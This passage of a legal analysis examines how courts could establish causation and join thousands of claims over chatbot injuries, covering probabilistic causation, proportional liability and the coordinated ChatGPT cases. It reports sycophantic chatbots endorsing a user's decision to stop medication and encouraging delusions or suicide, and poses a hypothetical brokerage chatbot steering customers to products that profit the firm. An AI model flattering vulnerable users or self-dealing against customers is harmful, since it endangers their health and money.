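The larger threat to plaintiffs is pre-emption, by which federal law displaces state law. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws, as Rinkerman notes. A recommendation does not itself displace state law, and neither does a presidential order, as the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests. If Congress does act, the effect on plaintiffs will depend largely on the statute's wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*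 (2008), the Supreme Court read a ban on additional state "requirements" for medical devices as covering ordinary tort claims. A similar phrase in an AI statute could bar every state claim over a shared flaw, unless Congress added a clause to preserve them.

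## Proving that the model caused a particular injury

A developer that breaches a legal duty owes damages only for the injuries that the breach caused. The usual test is whether the injury would have happened but for the breach. The claimant must prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. A claimant who shows a 51% chance that the developer caused her loss therefore recovers all of it, while one who shows a 49% chance recovers nothing.

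Suppose the man whose chatbot told him he was right to stop taking his medicine had already stopped when he asked. To win, he must show that reasonable care would have led the developer to fix or withhold the model, that a model without the flaw would have answered him differently, and that a different answer would have led him to resume his medicine in time to prevent the injury. If each step is 75% likely given the ones before it, all three together are only 42% likely (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), so he loses.

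Gabriel Weil expects many negligence claims to fail because the claimant must prove that reasonable care would have prevented the injury. Models are opaque, so a claimant will struggle to show that one more round of testing would have prevented a particular reply. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the standard of proof when it would exclude a whole category of deserving claimants. Where a seller failed to give a warning, for example, judges have let juries presume that the buyer would have heeded one. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, the jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Both rules would help the man with the medicine get his case to a jury, but the jury could still reject it, and judges apply such rules more generously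 when the evidence of carelessness is strong. After something like the April 2025 update, he would hardly need them to show what the developer would have done had it taken reasonable care, since OpenAI would presumably have left the previous version running.

### General and specific causation

When the evidence comes from studies of groups, courts usually split causation into two questions. A draft passage on toxic substances in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005) defines general causation as whether a substance can cause a disease, and specific causation as whether it caused the plaintiff's disease. Here, the general question might be whether a sycophantic chatbot can bring on psychosis in anyone, and the specific question is whether it did so in the woman who is suing.

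We know from everyday experience that a car crash can break a leg, so nobody needs this distinction there. Psychosis, like cancer, has many causes, and people who have never used a chatbot also develop it. To establish general causation, researchers compare people who used the model with people who did not. If users develop psychosis at a higher rate, there is an association, but the model may not be the cause. For example, lonely people may talk to chatbots more and also be more prone to psychosis. The American Law Institute stresses that deciding whether an association is causal takes judgment, and that reasonable scientists can disagree.

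A group study cannot identify which members of the group the model injured. On specific causation, though, a chatbot's victims have a transcript, while asbestos workers had no record of what the asbestos did to them on a given day. In *Garcia*, a jury could have drawn its own conclusion from the chatbot's last words to the boy and their timing. A transcript records what the chatbot wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of what the person would have done if the chatbot had written something else.

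### What OpenAI's figures can and cannot prove

The most widely quoted numbers on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

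The percentages cover only what users wrote. They don't show how the model replied or what happened next, and people who are already suicidal or psychotic also talk to chatbots, so the figures can't be used as counts of victims. A court also could not add up the weekly figures, because the same person may appear in many weeks and some people appear in both categories.

Some of the flagged users may not have been in danger. OpenAI warned that a system sensitive enough to catch rare conversations will also produce false positives. For example, if 0.05% of users were planning suicide, and the system caught 90% of them but also wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users, it would flag 0.145% of all users, which is close to the published figure. Fewer than a third of those flagged would be planning suicide. The estimates date from October 2025, and OpenAI cautioned that later measurements might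 not be comparable with them.

A claimant would need a comparison group, and a developer is unusually well placed to supply one. An A/B test resembles a medical trial if the developer assigns users at random, because lonely people are then about equally common in the groups using the old and new versions. Suppose each version goes to 5 million people for a week. At OpenAI's rate, 3,500 users of the old version would show signs of psychosis or mania. If the new version raised the rate by a fifth, 4,200 of its users would show such signs. The gap of 700 is about eight times the standard deviation of the difference, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Epidemiologists who study chemicals seldom get evidence that good. However, the developer holds the data and may prefer not to examine them, and the data cover signs of illness rather than hospital admissions.

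### Users who would have come to harm anyway

Suppose 5,000 of a model's 10 million users go into hospital with psychosis in an ordinary year, and 6,000 do in the year of a faulty update. If nothing else changed, the update caused 1,000 admissions, but nobody can tell which ones. If the court knows nothing more about a patient, the chance that the update caused their admission is 1,000 / 6,000, or 17%. More generally, if a flaw multiplies the risk by R, the chance is (R − 1) / R, which exceeds 50% only when R is greater than 2. This is why courts often ask whether a study found that the risk doubled.

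Pressman (2026), in *Probabilistic Tort Law*, compares two product cases from 1986 that fell on opposite sides of that line. In *Marder v. G.D. Searle*, an intrauterine device raised the risk of pelvic inflammatory disease from 3% to between 3.9% and 5.7%. The chance that it caused the plaintiff's illness was therefore between 23% and 47%, and she received nothing. In *Manko v. United States*, a swine flu vaccine multiplied the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, by about 3.4. The chance that it caused the plaintiff's illness was therefore about 71%, and the plaintiff received full damages.

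OpenAI's own tests suggest that chatbot cases could also fall on either side of the more-likely-than-not threshold. Clinicians found that the updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 39% fewer in difficult conversations about psychosis and similar conditions. If a court took the updated GPT-5 as its standard of a sound model, someone to whom GPT-4o gave a bad answer about suicide could argue that the flaw probably caused that answer (52%), but someone whose delusions it encouraged could not (39%). Neither number is reliable enough to settle causation. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were hard, its experts agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, and the tests measured bad answers rather than injuries. The law also does not require a developer to have released a later model sooner.

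The American Law Institute advises courts not to rigidly require a doubling of the risk, because claimants differ from the average person in a study. A patient who can rule out the other known causes of her illness has a better case than the group figure suggests, at least if those causes explain a good share of all cases, which they don't for many mental illnesses.

Defendants will also rely on differences between individual users. In the Raine case, Ramakrishnan notes, OpenAI alleges that Adam Raine was already mentally ill. Even if true, that would defeat causation only if he would have died anyway. An injury can have several but-for causes, as in the institute's example of a smoker who worked with asbestos. Smoking alone multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12, and smoking and asbestos together multiply it by 60. Asbestos therefore multiplies a smoker's risk by five, so if he worked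 with it and developed lung cancer, there is an 80% chance that he would have escaped the disease without the asbestos. An existing illness could similarly make a user more susceptible to a sycophantic model, which would strengthen the claim. Whether an illness strengthens or weakens a claim is a factual question about each user.

### The self-dealing chatbot

A hypothetical from the legal literature on AI class actions avoids these medical complications. A brokerage firm with a legal duty to act in its customers' best interests sells investments through a chatbot. Some products cost the customer more and earn the firm more, but they suit certain people, so a lawful chatbot would have steered 4,000 customers to them. The firm's chatbot steered 5,000. Each of the 5,000 therefore has a 20% chance of being one of the 1,000 victims, and no evidence distinguishes the victims from the rest.

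Suppose 5,000 people each lose $1,000, and there is a 20% chance that the model's wrong recommendation caused any given person's loss. The model would then have caused about $1 million of harm. The firm pays nothing under the ordinary standard, because no one can show that the model more likely than not caused their loss. Under proportional liability, each person recovers their loss multiplied by the probability that the firm caused it, which is $200 per person and $1 million in total.

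If the chatbot steers an extra 6,000 people to the costlier product rather than 1,000, then 60% of its 10,000 buyers are victims. Each buyer can therefore say that the flaw was more likely than not the cause of their loss. All 10,000 recover in full, and the firm pays for 4,000 losses it did not cause.

| | 1,000 extra customers | 6,000 extra customers |
|---|---|---|
| Customers a lawful chatbot would have steered | 4,000 | 4,000 |
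| Customers the flawed chatbot steered | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that any one of them is a victim | 20% | 60% |
| Harm caused by the flaw | $1 million | $6 million |
| Damages under the ordinary standard | $0 | $10 million |
| Damages under proportional liability | $1 million | $6 million |

The jump happens at 4,000 extra customers, where the chance is exactly 50% and the firm owes nothing. One more victim makes it liable for about $8 million. Lawyers will therefore fight over the baseline, which experts must estimate. If the chatbot steered 8,200 people, raising the baseline estimate from 4,000 to 4,200 lowers the chance from 51% to 49%, and the firm goes from being liable to all of them to being liable to none.

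Proportional liability produces the right total payment but the wrong individual payments. In the original example, each victim loses $1,000 and receives $200, while 4,000 people who lost nothing through the flaw also receive $200 each. The 20% figure is correct only if the flaw never pushed anyone away from the costlier product. If it pushed 1,500 people towards the product and 500 away, the chatbot would still have steered 5,000 people to it, but 30% of them would be victims.

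### Why a sound model may not settle the question

The result a sound model would have given each customer is better evidence than an average, but it can depend on which sound model is used for comparison. Engineers can usually build several acceptable models for one task, and these models produce different results for some individuals. Two diagnostic models that each classify 900 out of 1,000 scans correctly can disagree about as many as 200 of them. If the flawed model missed a patient's tumour, one acceptable model might have detected it while another would have missed it too.

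Tort law has faced this difficulty before, and Gilboa (2019) calls it causal underdetermination in *Multiple Reasonable Behaviors Cases*. When a defendant could have behaved reasonably in more than one way, the but-for test can give contradictory answers. Gilboa argues that courts tend to mistake this for a lack of causation. A developer will point to an acceptable model that would have made the same mistake. The correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured would help the developer, because a claimant gains little from a comparison with a rival model that fails on the same cases. The claimant is better off when one alternative is the obvious comparison, as the previous version of GPT-4o is for the April update.

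A single model can also give the same person different answers. New York City's official chatbot once told a reporter that landlords had to accept housing vouchers, then told ten of the reporter's colleagues that they did not. If a lawful chatbot would have recommended the costlier product to a particular customer three times out of ten, there may be no fact about what it would have told her that day.

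Repeated testing solves part of this problem. Experts could put a customer's questions to each chatbot 1,000 times and compare how often each recommends the costlier product. Suppose the firm has 1,500 cautious savers, to whom a lawful chatbot recommends that product 5% of the time and the flawed one 40% of the time. The flawed chatbot steered 600 of them, and a lawful one would have steered 75, so each of the 600 has an 87.5% chance of being a victim. All 600 can recover under the ordinary standard. For the remaining 4,400 customers, the chance falls from 20%, which was the average across both groups, to about 11%.

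### Rerunning the data

The same literature offers a medical example in which rerunning works well. A company screens patients for early cancers with Algorithm A, which its designers built negligently. Algorithm Z meets the standard of care. A patient has a claim if A misdiagnosed her, Z would have diagnosed her correctly, and the error injured her. Because the company still has her data, an expert can run it through Z and see. For one patient this costs more than asking a doctor to testify. For thousands, the experts have to establish only once that Z is a fair standard, after which each further patient costs very little, though doctors may still have to assess how much the delay harmed her. (Whether American courts would let a class of patients rely on this is a separate question, since the Supreme Court has been wary of statistical proof in class actions.)

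A scan is a fixed input, but a user's tenth message in a conversation depends on the model's first nine replies. If an expert gives a sound model the transcript up to that point, the model has to continue a conversation that the flawed model has already influenced. If the expert starts again from the first message, somebody has to guess how the user would have replied to the sound model. Rerunning therefore works much better for a short exchange about medicine than for six months of conversation with a companion chatbot, but the worst injuries so far have tended to come from long conversations.

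Any rerun also depends on what the parties kept. The chat logs show what each user asked and read, and when, but the experts also need the weights of the version that answered, the system prompt, any stored memory of earlier conversations, any web pages the model retrieved, and the settings that control how random its output is. They need records of which version was running, because during the weekend of the April update users could have been using the new model with its original system prompt, the new model with the amended prompt, or the old model, depending on the hour. OpenAI has since begun to reroute some sensitive conversations to safer models, so the name on the user's screen may not identify the model that replied.

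A model's weights are cheap to keep. A trillion of them, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive, although running the model again takes expensive chips. Logs are harder to keep because users have good reasons to want them deleted. American litigants must preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. If a party carelessly loses electronic records, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge order measures to repair the harm. The judge can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavorable to that party only if it meant to deprive its opponent of them. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by news publishers, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds. The order lapsed that September.

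Claimants who used a model through a deployer may have to get the logs from one company and the weights from another. With downloadable models, there may be no central log. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack, where victims will find it harder to show which model the attacker used if the developer released the weights than if it provided access through an API. A user can partly protect herself by exporting her conversations before she deletes her account.

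### Why courts have resisted proportional liability

Proportional liability for mass injuries goes back to David Rosenberg's *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984). Rosenberg was thinking of asbestos and DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. The preponderance rule often made it impossible for victims to prove causation, and the cost of trying each case separately discouraged lawyers, so the law neither compensated victims nor deterred manufacturers. In 1996 Rosenberg added that people who could choose the procedure would want courts to handle all such claims collectively. Alexandra Lahav's *Chancy Causation in Tort Law* (2022) named the underlying problem that some causes can be attributed only as a matter of probability.

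Most courts have declined to follow Rosenberg, partly because they use individual causation to limit liability. Gifford (2006) compares mass torts with workers' compensation, which also pays people regardless of fault. The legislatures that created workers' compensation specified who was entitled to payment and who had to pay, but judges who drop individual causation have no such rules to apply. If a 20% chance of causation entitles a plaintiff to 20% of the damages, a 1% chance presumably entitles a plaintiff to 1%, and nearly every user of a popular model who falls ill could file a claim. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* warns that relaxing the proof requirements would invite speculative suits, and observes that courts have rejected broad collective liability when lawyers asked for it openly.

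Judges have gone further when the uncertainty was about who made a product. Under market share liability, which California's Supreme Court adopted in 1980 for the drug DES, a plaintiff who cannot identify the manufacturer recovers a share of her damages from each company that might have made what her mother took. But *Beyond Market Share Liability* explains that courts then confined the rule to perfectly interchangeable products, so they have applied it to very few. Copies of one model are interchangeable, but the brokerage's customers already know whose chatbot they used and are uncertain whether it caused their losses.

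Medical malpractice offers a closer precedent. In 24 states, a patient can recover for the loss of a chance. If she already had a 60% risk of dying, a doctor's negligence raised it to 100%, and she died, her family can claim 40% of the value of her life. Pressman would extend this to every tort, and would also reduce the damages of people who now recover in full, such as the plaintiff in *Manko*. Most courts subtract the original risk from the increased risk, which can award too little. If negligence raises the risk of a $200 loss from 2% to 10%, subtraction gives each injured person 8% of $200, or $16. But the negligence caused eight in every ten of those injuries, so each person should receive 80% of $200, or $160.

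Defenders of the all-or-nothing rule cannot count on its mistakes cancelling out in a correlated failure. Pressman accepts that a defendant whose cases are spread evenly across all probabilities would pay about the same total under either rule, because it would pay too little in some cases and too much in others. But if the court cannot tell the brokerage's 5,000 customers apart, every claim has the same 20% probability, and there is no group at 80% to offset them.

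That is a good reason to treat these cases differently, but it doesn't supply the boundaries that Gifford finds missing. A legislature could set them by specifying the injuries covered, the sound model to use as the baseline, and the minimum probability required to claim. Judges are more likely to keep doing what Ramakrishnan describes, leaving the standard of proof unchanged and sending doubtful cases to the jury when the developer's conduct looks bad enough.

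## Joining thousands of American claims

Proving that a model caused one person's injury can cost more than the person would recover. Suppose a user has a good claim for $100,000 but would have to spend $170,000 on expert analysis of the model and $30,000 on evidence about her own case to win it. American courts rarely make the loser pay the winner's costs, so she could win and still end up $100,000 worse off. If 100 users with claims like hers split the cost of the expert work, each would spend $31,700 and keep $68,300. There are five main ways to join such claims.

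| Route | Who decides | Whom the result binds | What stays individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action | One judge, sometimes with a jury | Everyone in the class who does not leave it | Often only the amount of damages |
| Federal multidistrict litigation | One judge before trial, usually the original courts at trial | Each plaintiff, in her own case | Causation, damages and the choice to settle |
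| California coordination | One state judge, before and during trial | Each plaintiff, in her own case | Causation, damages and the choice to settle |
| Mass arbitration | Private arbitrators | Each claimant and the company | Nearly everything |
| Suit by a state attorney general | A court in that state | The state and the company | Victims' own claims for injury, which usually survive |

### Why class actions for personal injury are rare

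In a class action, named plaintiffs represent everyone in a defined group. Under Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can certify a class only if it has too many members for all of them to practically join one suit as plaintiffs, they share a question of law or fact, the named plaintiffs' claims are typical, and those plaintiffs will represent the others adequately. In most suits for damages, the shared questions must also predominate over the individual ones, and a class action must be better than the alternatives. Members receive notice and may leave, but the result binds everyone who stays, including people who never read the notice.

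A class action would suit a million people who each lost $300 in the same way, but it suits bodily injury much less well, mainly because of two asbestos cases. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), 20 companies had agreed to settle with a class of people who had been exposed to their asbestos but had not yet sued, possibly millions of them. The Supreme Court rejected the class. Its members had been exposed to different products for different lengths of time, some had cancer while others had no symptoms, some smoked, and their states had different laws. Their interests also conflicted, since sick members wanted generous payments at once and healthy ones wanted a fund that would still have money decades later. Users of a sycophantic model would differ in much the same ways.

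The lawyers in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999) tried to use a class that members cannot leave, which Rule 23 allows when a limited fund is too small to pay everyone. Their settlement was worth $1.535 billion, almost all of it from insurers. The asbestos company Fibreboard would contribute $500,000 of its own money and keep a business worth about $235 million. The Court ruled that the parties could not create a limited fund just by agreeing on a figure. They had to prove that the available money could not cover the claims, and all of it had to go to the claimants. A solvent developer therefore can't use this kind of class to settle with every victim of a correlated failure and continue business as before.

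*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) made it harder to show that a class shares any question. About 1.5 million women alleged discrimination in pay and promotion, but Wal-Mart left those decisions largely to local managers. The majority held that no single answer could explain why thousands of managers had each passed over particular women. The Court also rejected "Trial by Formula", in which a judge would try a sample of the claims and apply the average result to everyone else, because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend itself against each woman's claim.

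Five years later the Court allowed one kind of statistical proof. In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), 3,344 workers at a pork plant sought pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so an expert filmed 744 instances and calculated averages. The Court upheld the workers' $2.9 million verdict because each worker could have used the same averages in an individual suit.

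That reasoning would help some of the self-dealing brokerage's customers. Each of the 600 cautious savers has an 87.5% chance of being a victim and could win alone with the test results, so the 600 could probably use those results as a class. The other 4,400 customers, each with about an 11% chance, could do neither. A class action therefore doesn't introduce proportional liability by itself. A legislature or a court would first have to change what each person must prove.

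A federal class seeking damages must also exclude people the flaw never hurt. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. Only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to outside businesses could recover damages for that mistake. Like the other 6,332, a user who only asked a sycophantic model for a soup recipe was not hurt by the flaw and could not recover damages for it.

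### One model and many conversations

If Wal-Mart had used one algorithm to choose whom to promote, the women could have tested it and asked a single question on behalf of them all. Claims become more alike when one model replaces many human decision-makers. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2025), for example, a federal judge in California let job applicants aged 40 and over proceed together against a company whose software had helped employers screen them. This was a collective action, which people must choose to join and which is easier to start than a class action. Defendants in such cases usually reply that people still made the decisions. Landlords who set rents with RealPage's pricing software argued that it only made recommendations, which each landlord could reject.

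Personalised output, by contrast, makes claims less alike. A brokerage that once sent every customer the same brochure can now have a chatbot hold a different conversation with each, even when their circumstances are identical. If customers sue for deception, a court may have to read the conversations one at a time. But human brokers never gave identical advice either, so a chatbot makes a class harder to certify only where it replaces something uniform, such as the brochure.

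Three suits against OpenAI from October 2026 show how much conversations with the same model can differ. In a press release, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded Mathias Habib, aged 15, that life was suffering and death was freedom. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026), Habib's father counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his son's sessions. Mariah Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Garrett Works wanted an authoritative source of information. Both say the chatbot made them psychotic. The plaintiffs blame the same tendency in the model, but a jury that read the transcript from one case would learn very little about the other two.

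### Claims about training and claims about replies

An alignment failure produces both effects, because the model has the same disposition with every user but gives them different replies. Which effect matters more depends on what the plaintiffs say the developer did wrong. Their claim is upstream if it concerns training or release, and downstream if it concerns a particular output.

Copyright suits show the difference. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a judge certified a class of authors and publishers whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. The company had downloaded all the books in the same way, and a list of files could identify them. When authors sue over what a model writes, someone has to compare each output with each book. *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein let such a claim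 against OpenAI proceed in October 2025 after considering two outputs about George R. R. Martin's novels. Two outputs were enough at that early stage, but they would not settle whether ChatGPT had copied other authors.

Whether OpenAI was careless in training, testing and launching the April 2025 update also has the same answer for every user. But each person's conversation and injury would need separate proof, so in bodily injury claims the individual questions would probably still predominate.

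One compromise is an issue class, in which a court decides only the shared questions for everyone. Florida's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Engle v. Liggett Group* (2006). It broke up a class of perhaps 700,000 smokers but let them sue one by one, relying on the jury's findings that cigarettes cause certain diseases and that the tobacco companies had been negligent. An issue class would spare the victims of a faulty model the most expensive part of their cases, but they would still need thousands of trials or a settlement. Federal courts also disagree about how freely Rule 23 allows issue classes.

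Plaintiffs can also choose a claim in which individual causation matters little. Subscribers might argue that they paid $20 a month for a model less safe than its developer had advertised. A judge could certify that class more readily because its members all saw much the same advertising and paid the same price. But the claims that are easiest to join tend to be those in which each person has the least at stake. The man who stopped taking his medicine would get at most a few months' subscription fees from this one.

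The proposed class actions against OpenAI fit this pattern because they concern practices that affected users in the same way. One, which Bernard and Hendrix list among October's suits, is about collecting children's data. Another accuses the company of letting outside reviewers read users' conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

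Legislatures could make claims easier to join by letting anyone whom a company subjects to a forbidden system recover a fixed sum, whatever the system then did. In *Baker v. CVS*, a job applicant alleged that the pharmacy chain's AI video interviews amounted to lie detector tests, which Massachusetts bans as a condition of employment. On that theory, everyone who took the interview had the same claim, including those who got the job. Under such a rule, however, a company may pay a great deal for a violation that hurt few people, and after *TransUnion* many of those who weren't hurt could sue only in state courts.

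### Multidistrict litigation and Rule 16.1

Most American mass torts proceed as multidistrict litigation (MDL). When federal cases in different districts share a question of fact, a panel of seven judges can send them to one judge for all pretrial work. That judge manages the exchange of evidence, decides which experts may testify, and rules on motions to end cases early. Cases that are still unresolved normally return to their original courts for trial, but most settle first.

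Each plaintiff in a multidistrict litigation (MDL) keeps her own case, which nobody can settle without her consent, and must prove her own injury. But in practice she gives up much of her control, because the judge appoints a few lawyers to lead for all the plaintiffs and one ruling can end thousands of cases. In 2022 the judge in the MDL over the heartburn drug Zantac rejected the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, meaning whether the drug could cause cancer, so the strength of any individual's evidence made no difference.

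The panel granted 21 of the 32 requests it considered in 2025, according to the law firm Dechert, and 158 MDLs were pending in January 2026. It tended to agree when defendants shared defences and to hesitate when it could not tell how many defendants and claims the proceeding might include. A request to join claims over one flaw in one developer's model should therefore do well, but a request to join claims against the whole industry for sycophancy might not.

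In April 2025 the panel merged roughly a dozen copyright suits against OpenAI for pretrial work, including the one before Stein. Michigan Public (2026) reports that families of people killed or hurt in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco. The families say OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for violent planning and failed to tell the authorities. Because all seven suits are in one district, a local judge can manage them together without the panel.

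Rule 16.1, which took effect on 1 December 2025, is the first federal rule written specifically for MDLs. It encourages the judge to hold an early conference and get a report from the parties beforehand. The report covers matters such as whether to appoint lead lawyers, how to pay them, and how and when the two sides will exchange the factual basis of their claims and defences. This exchange is a response to companies' complaints that large MDLs attract people who never used the product or never fell ill. Most of the rule is phrased as what judges "should" do, so they have a lot of discretion in applying it.

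An early exchange of information ought to work unusually well in chatbot cases because a chatbot's logs can show who used the faulty version, whereas someone who took a heartburn pill in 2009 may have no receipt. The exchange would weed out people who never encountered the flaw, though not those who encountered it without being hurt.

### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

State courts have their own ways of joining cases, and the main group of injury claims against OpenAI is in California state court. A company can often move a case to federal court when the plaintiff comes from another state, but normally not when the plaintiff has sued in the company's home state. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, so plaintiffs who sue it in California can usually stay in state court.

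The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joins twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. Under California law, one judge may hear cases from several counties "for all purposes" if they share a question of fact or law and joining them would promote justice. Whether common questions predominate is only one factor, along with convenience, the progress of each case, the risk of conflicting rulings and the prospects of settlement. Under federal Rule 23, by contrast, a damages class usually fails if they do not predominate.

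Efforts to join the American claims began on 14 November 2025, when the Social Media Victims Law Center, the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) and the Lanier Law Firm filed a petition covering eight cases. They had filed seven of the cases on 6 November, and the eighth was the Raine family's suit of August 2025. Five cases concerned deaths, including those of two boys, aged 16 and 17. The plaintiffs in the other three, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, had survived what the petition called AI-related delusional disorder. All eight cases involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025.

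Most of the common questions in the petition were upstream ones, such as whether OpenAI had released ChatGPT without reasonable testing and safeguards, and whether it had failed to warn of dangers it knew about. Another was whether it had designed the product to make people dependent, through memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, constant prompting to continue and availability at any hour. The plaintiffs also expected OpenAI to raise the same defences in every case. They estimated that preparing the cases would take testimony from at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses. If the eight cases had gone ahead separately, those 20 employees might have had to testify up to 160 times between them.

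The petitioners had strong precedents. In *McGhan Medical v. Superior Court* (1992), a trial judge had refused to coordinate about 600 breast implant cases because they involved different implants, makers, warnings and injuries. A California appeal court overruled the judge because lawyers could still prepare the cases more efficiently together. In *Ford Motor Warranty Cases* (2017), another appeal court rejected the argument that coordination was pointless because each car had its own repair history. By comparison, eight cases against the same defendants over one version of one model are very similar.

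In December the Judicial Council assigned a judge to consider the petition, as Kerschner, Ross and Gibbons (2026) note in *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. At the hearing on 30 January 2026, OpenAI and Sam Altman supported the petition. Two plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. The bank is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, the Connecticut woman whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) attributes the objections to one plaintiffs' lawyer.

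Judge Stephen Murphy's order doesn't record the reasons for these objections, but the Raines clearly had more to lose than OpenAI. Their case was the first, and they had their own law firm, Edelson. Coordination meant that their case would lose its head start and that lawyers from other firms might lead it. OpenAI could expect one set of rulings, fewer repeated depositions, and the delay it had already sought by asking for a stay. Murphy removed that request from the calendar because his order made it unnecessary.

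Murphy granted the petition on 3 February. He found the cases complex and suitable for coordination, recommended San Francisco as the site, and paused them until a trial judge took over. His order doesn't list the common questions, though Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* states that the court found common questions of law and fact. Four later cases had joined the original eight, making twelve. The plaintiffs had listed a thirteenth, *Knowlton*, in a spreadsheet they emailed to the court, but Murphy left it out because he saw no sign that they had given proper notice. That probably explains the Daily Journal's count of 13. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the Judicial Council had agreed to an initial batch of ten.

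Judge Ethan Schulman now presides over the proceeding, in which Microsoft is also a defendant. In August he approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs, a liaison lawyer and a six-member steering committee, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). He told them to work together "without undue disagreement or delay" and said he would replace them if they did not. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service", not a product, so Schulman may have to decide for all the cases whether it is a product. Tech Justice Law expects the Habib, Hill and Works suits to join the proceeding. At the start of December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible.

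The petitioners said they were investigating dozens of further claims, and adding them could make it harder to stay in state court. Under a 2005 federal statute, a company sued in state court, even in its home state, can move a "mass action" to federal court if at least 100 plaintiffs propose to try their claims jointly. In *Corber v. Xanodyne* (2014), the federal appeals court that covers California treated a request for coordination "for all purposes" as such a proposal. Plaintiffs' lawyers who want to stay in state court therefore word their petitions carefully.

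Coordination also leaves out everyone who sued in federal court. Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI there over the same killings, and Courthouse News notes that the two estates make the same kinds of claim. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to dismiss or pause this suit, partly because he doubted that the state proceedings would resolve it. According to the Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and harm to others. State and federal courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the model's role in the same deaths.

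### What a state can recover

A state attorney general can sue for the whole state without asking a judge to certify a class, because the suit is in the state's own name. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed Florida in suing OpenAI, each in its own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the eight October complaints, which the same outside lawyers helped bring. Nine courts will still consider many of the same claims in parallel, because neither the federal panel nor California's Judicial Council can merge cases from the courts of different states.

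The states chose claims about OpenAI's own conduct, mainly its public statements, so they have less need to prove what ChatGPT wrote to any particular person. They cite individual harms as examples, including encouragement of suicide, dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. Iowa has added a separate count over how OpenAI tested its autonomous agents.

States can also obtain money that private plaintiffs cannot. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a public prosecutor can seek a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 a violation. The state did not have to prove that any individual patient had relied on the marketing. If a correlated failure cost a million Californians $300 each, and a court counted one violation per person, the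 losses would total $300 million but the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion. A judge would probably set a much lower figure, since the statute requires judges to consider factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct and the defendant's assets.

California joined the litigation in November. KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everybody shares, such as clean air, and a court can order whoever caused it to pay to fix it. California's courts have interpreted the term broadly. In 2019, three companies that promoted lead paint decades earlier agreed to pay $305 million towards removing it from homes, after an appeal court upheld most of a judgment against them.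 Courts elsewhere have been more sceptical. Oklahoma's Supreme Court, for example, threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids in 2021.

Penalties go to the government, though, and money paid under a nuisance order goes toward reducing a continuing danger. A state can often recover money that customers paid, but not a victim's damages for pain or lost earnings. The man with the medicine would normally keep his own right to sue, and he might benefit from documents the state had uncovered. If the state took most of what the developer could pay, however, little would be left for him to collect.

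### Arbitration clauses and the plaintiffs' reply

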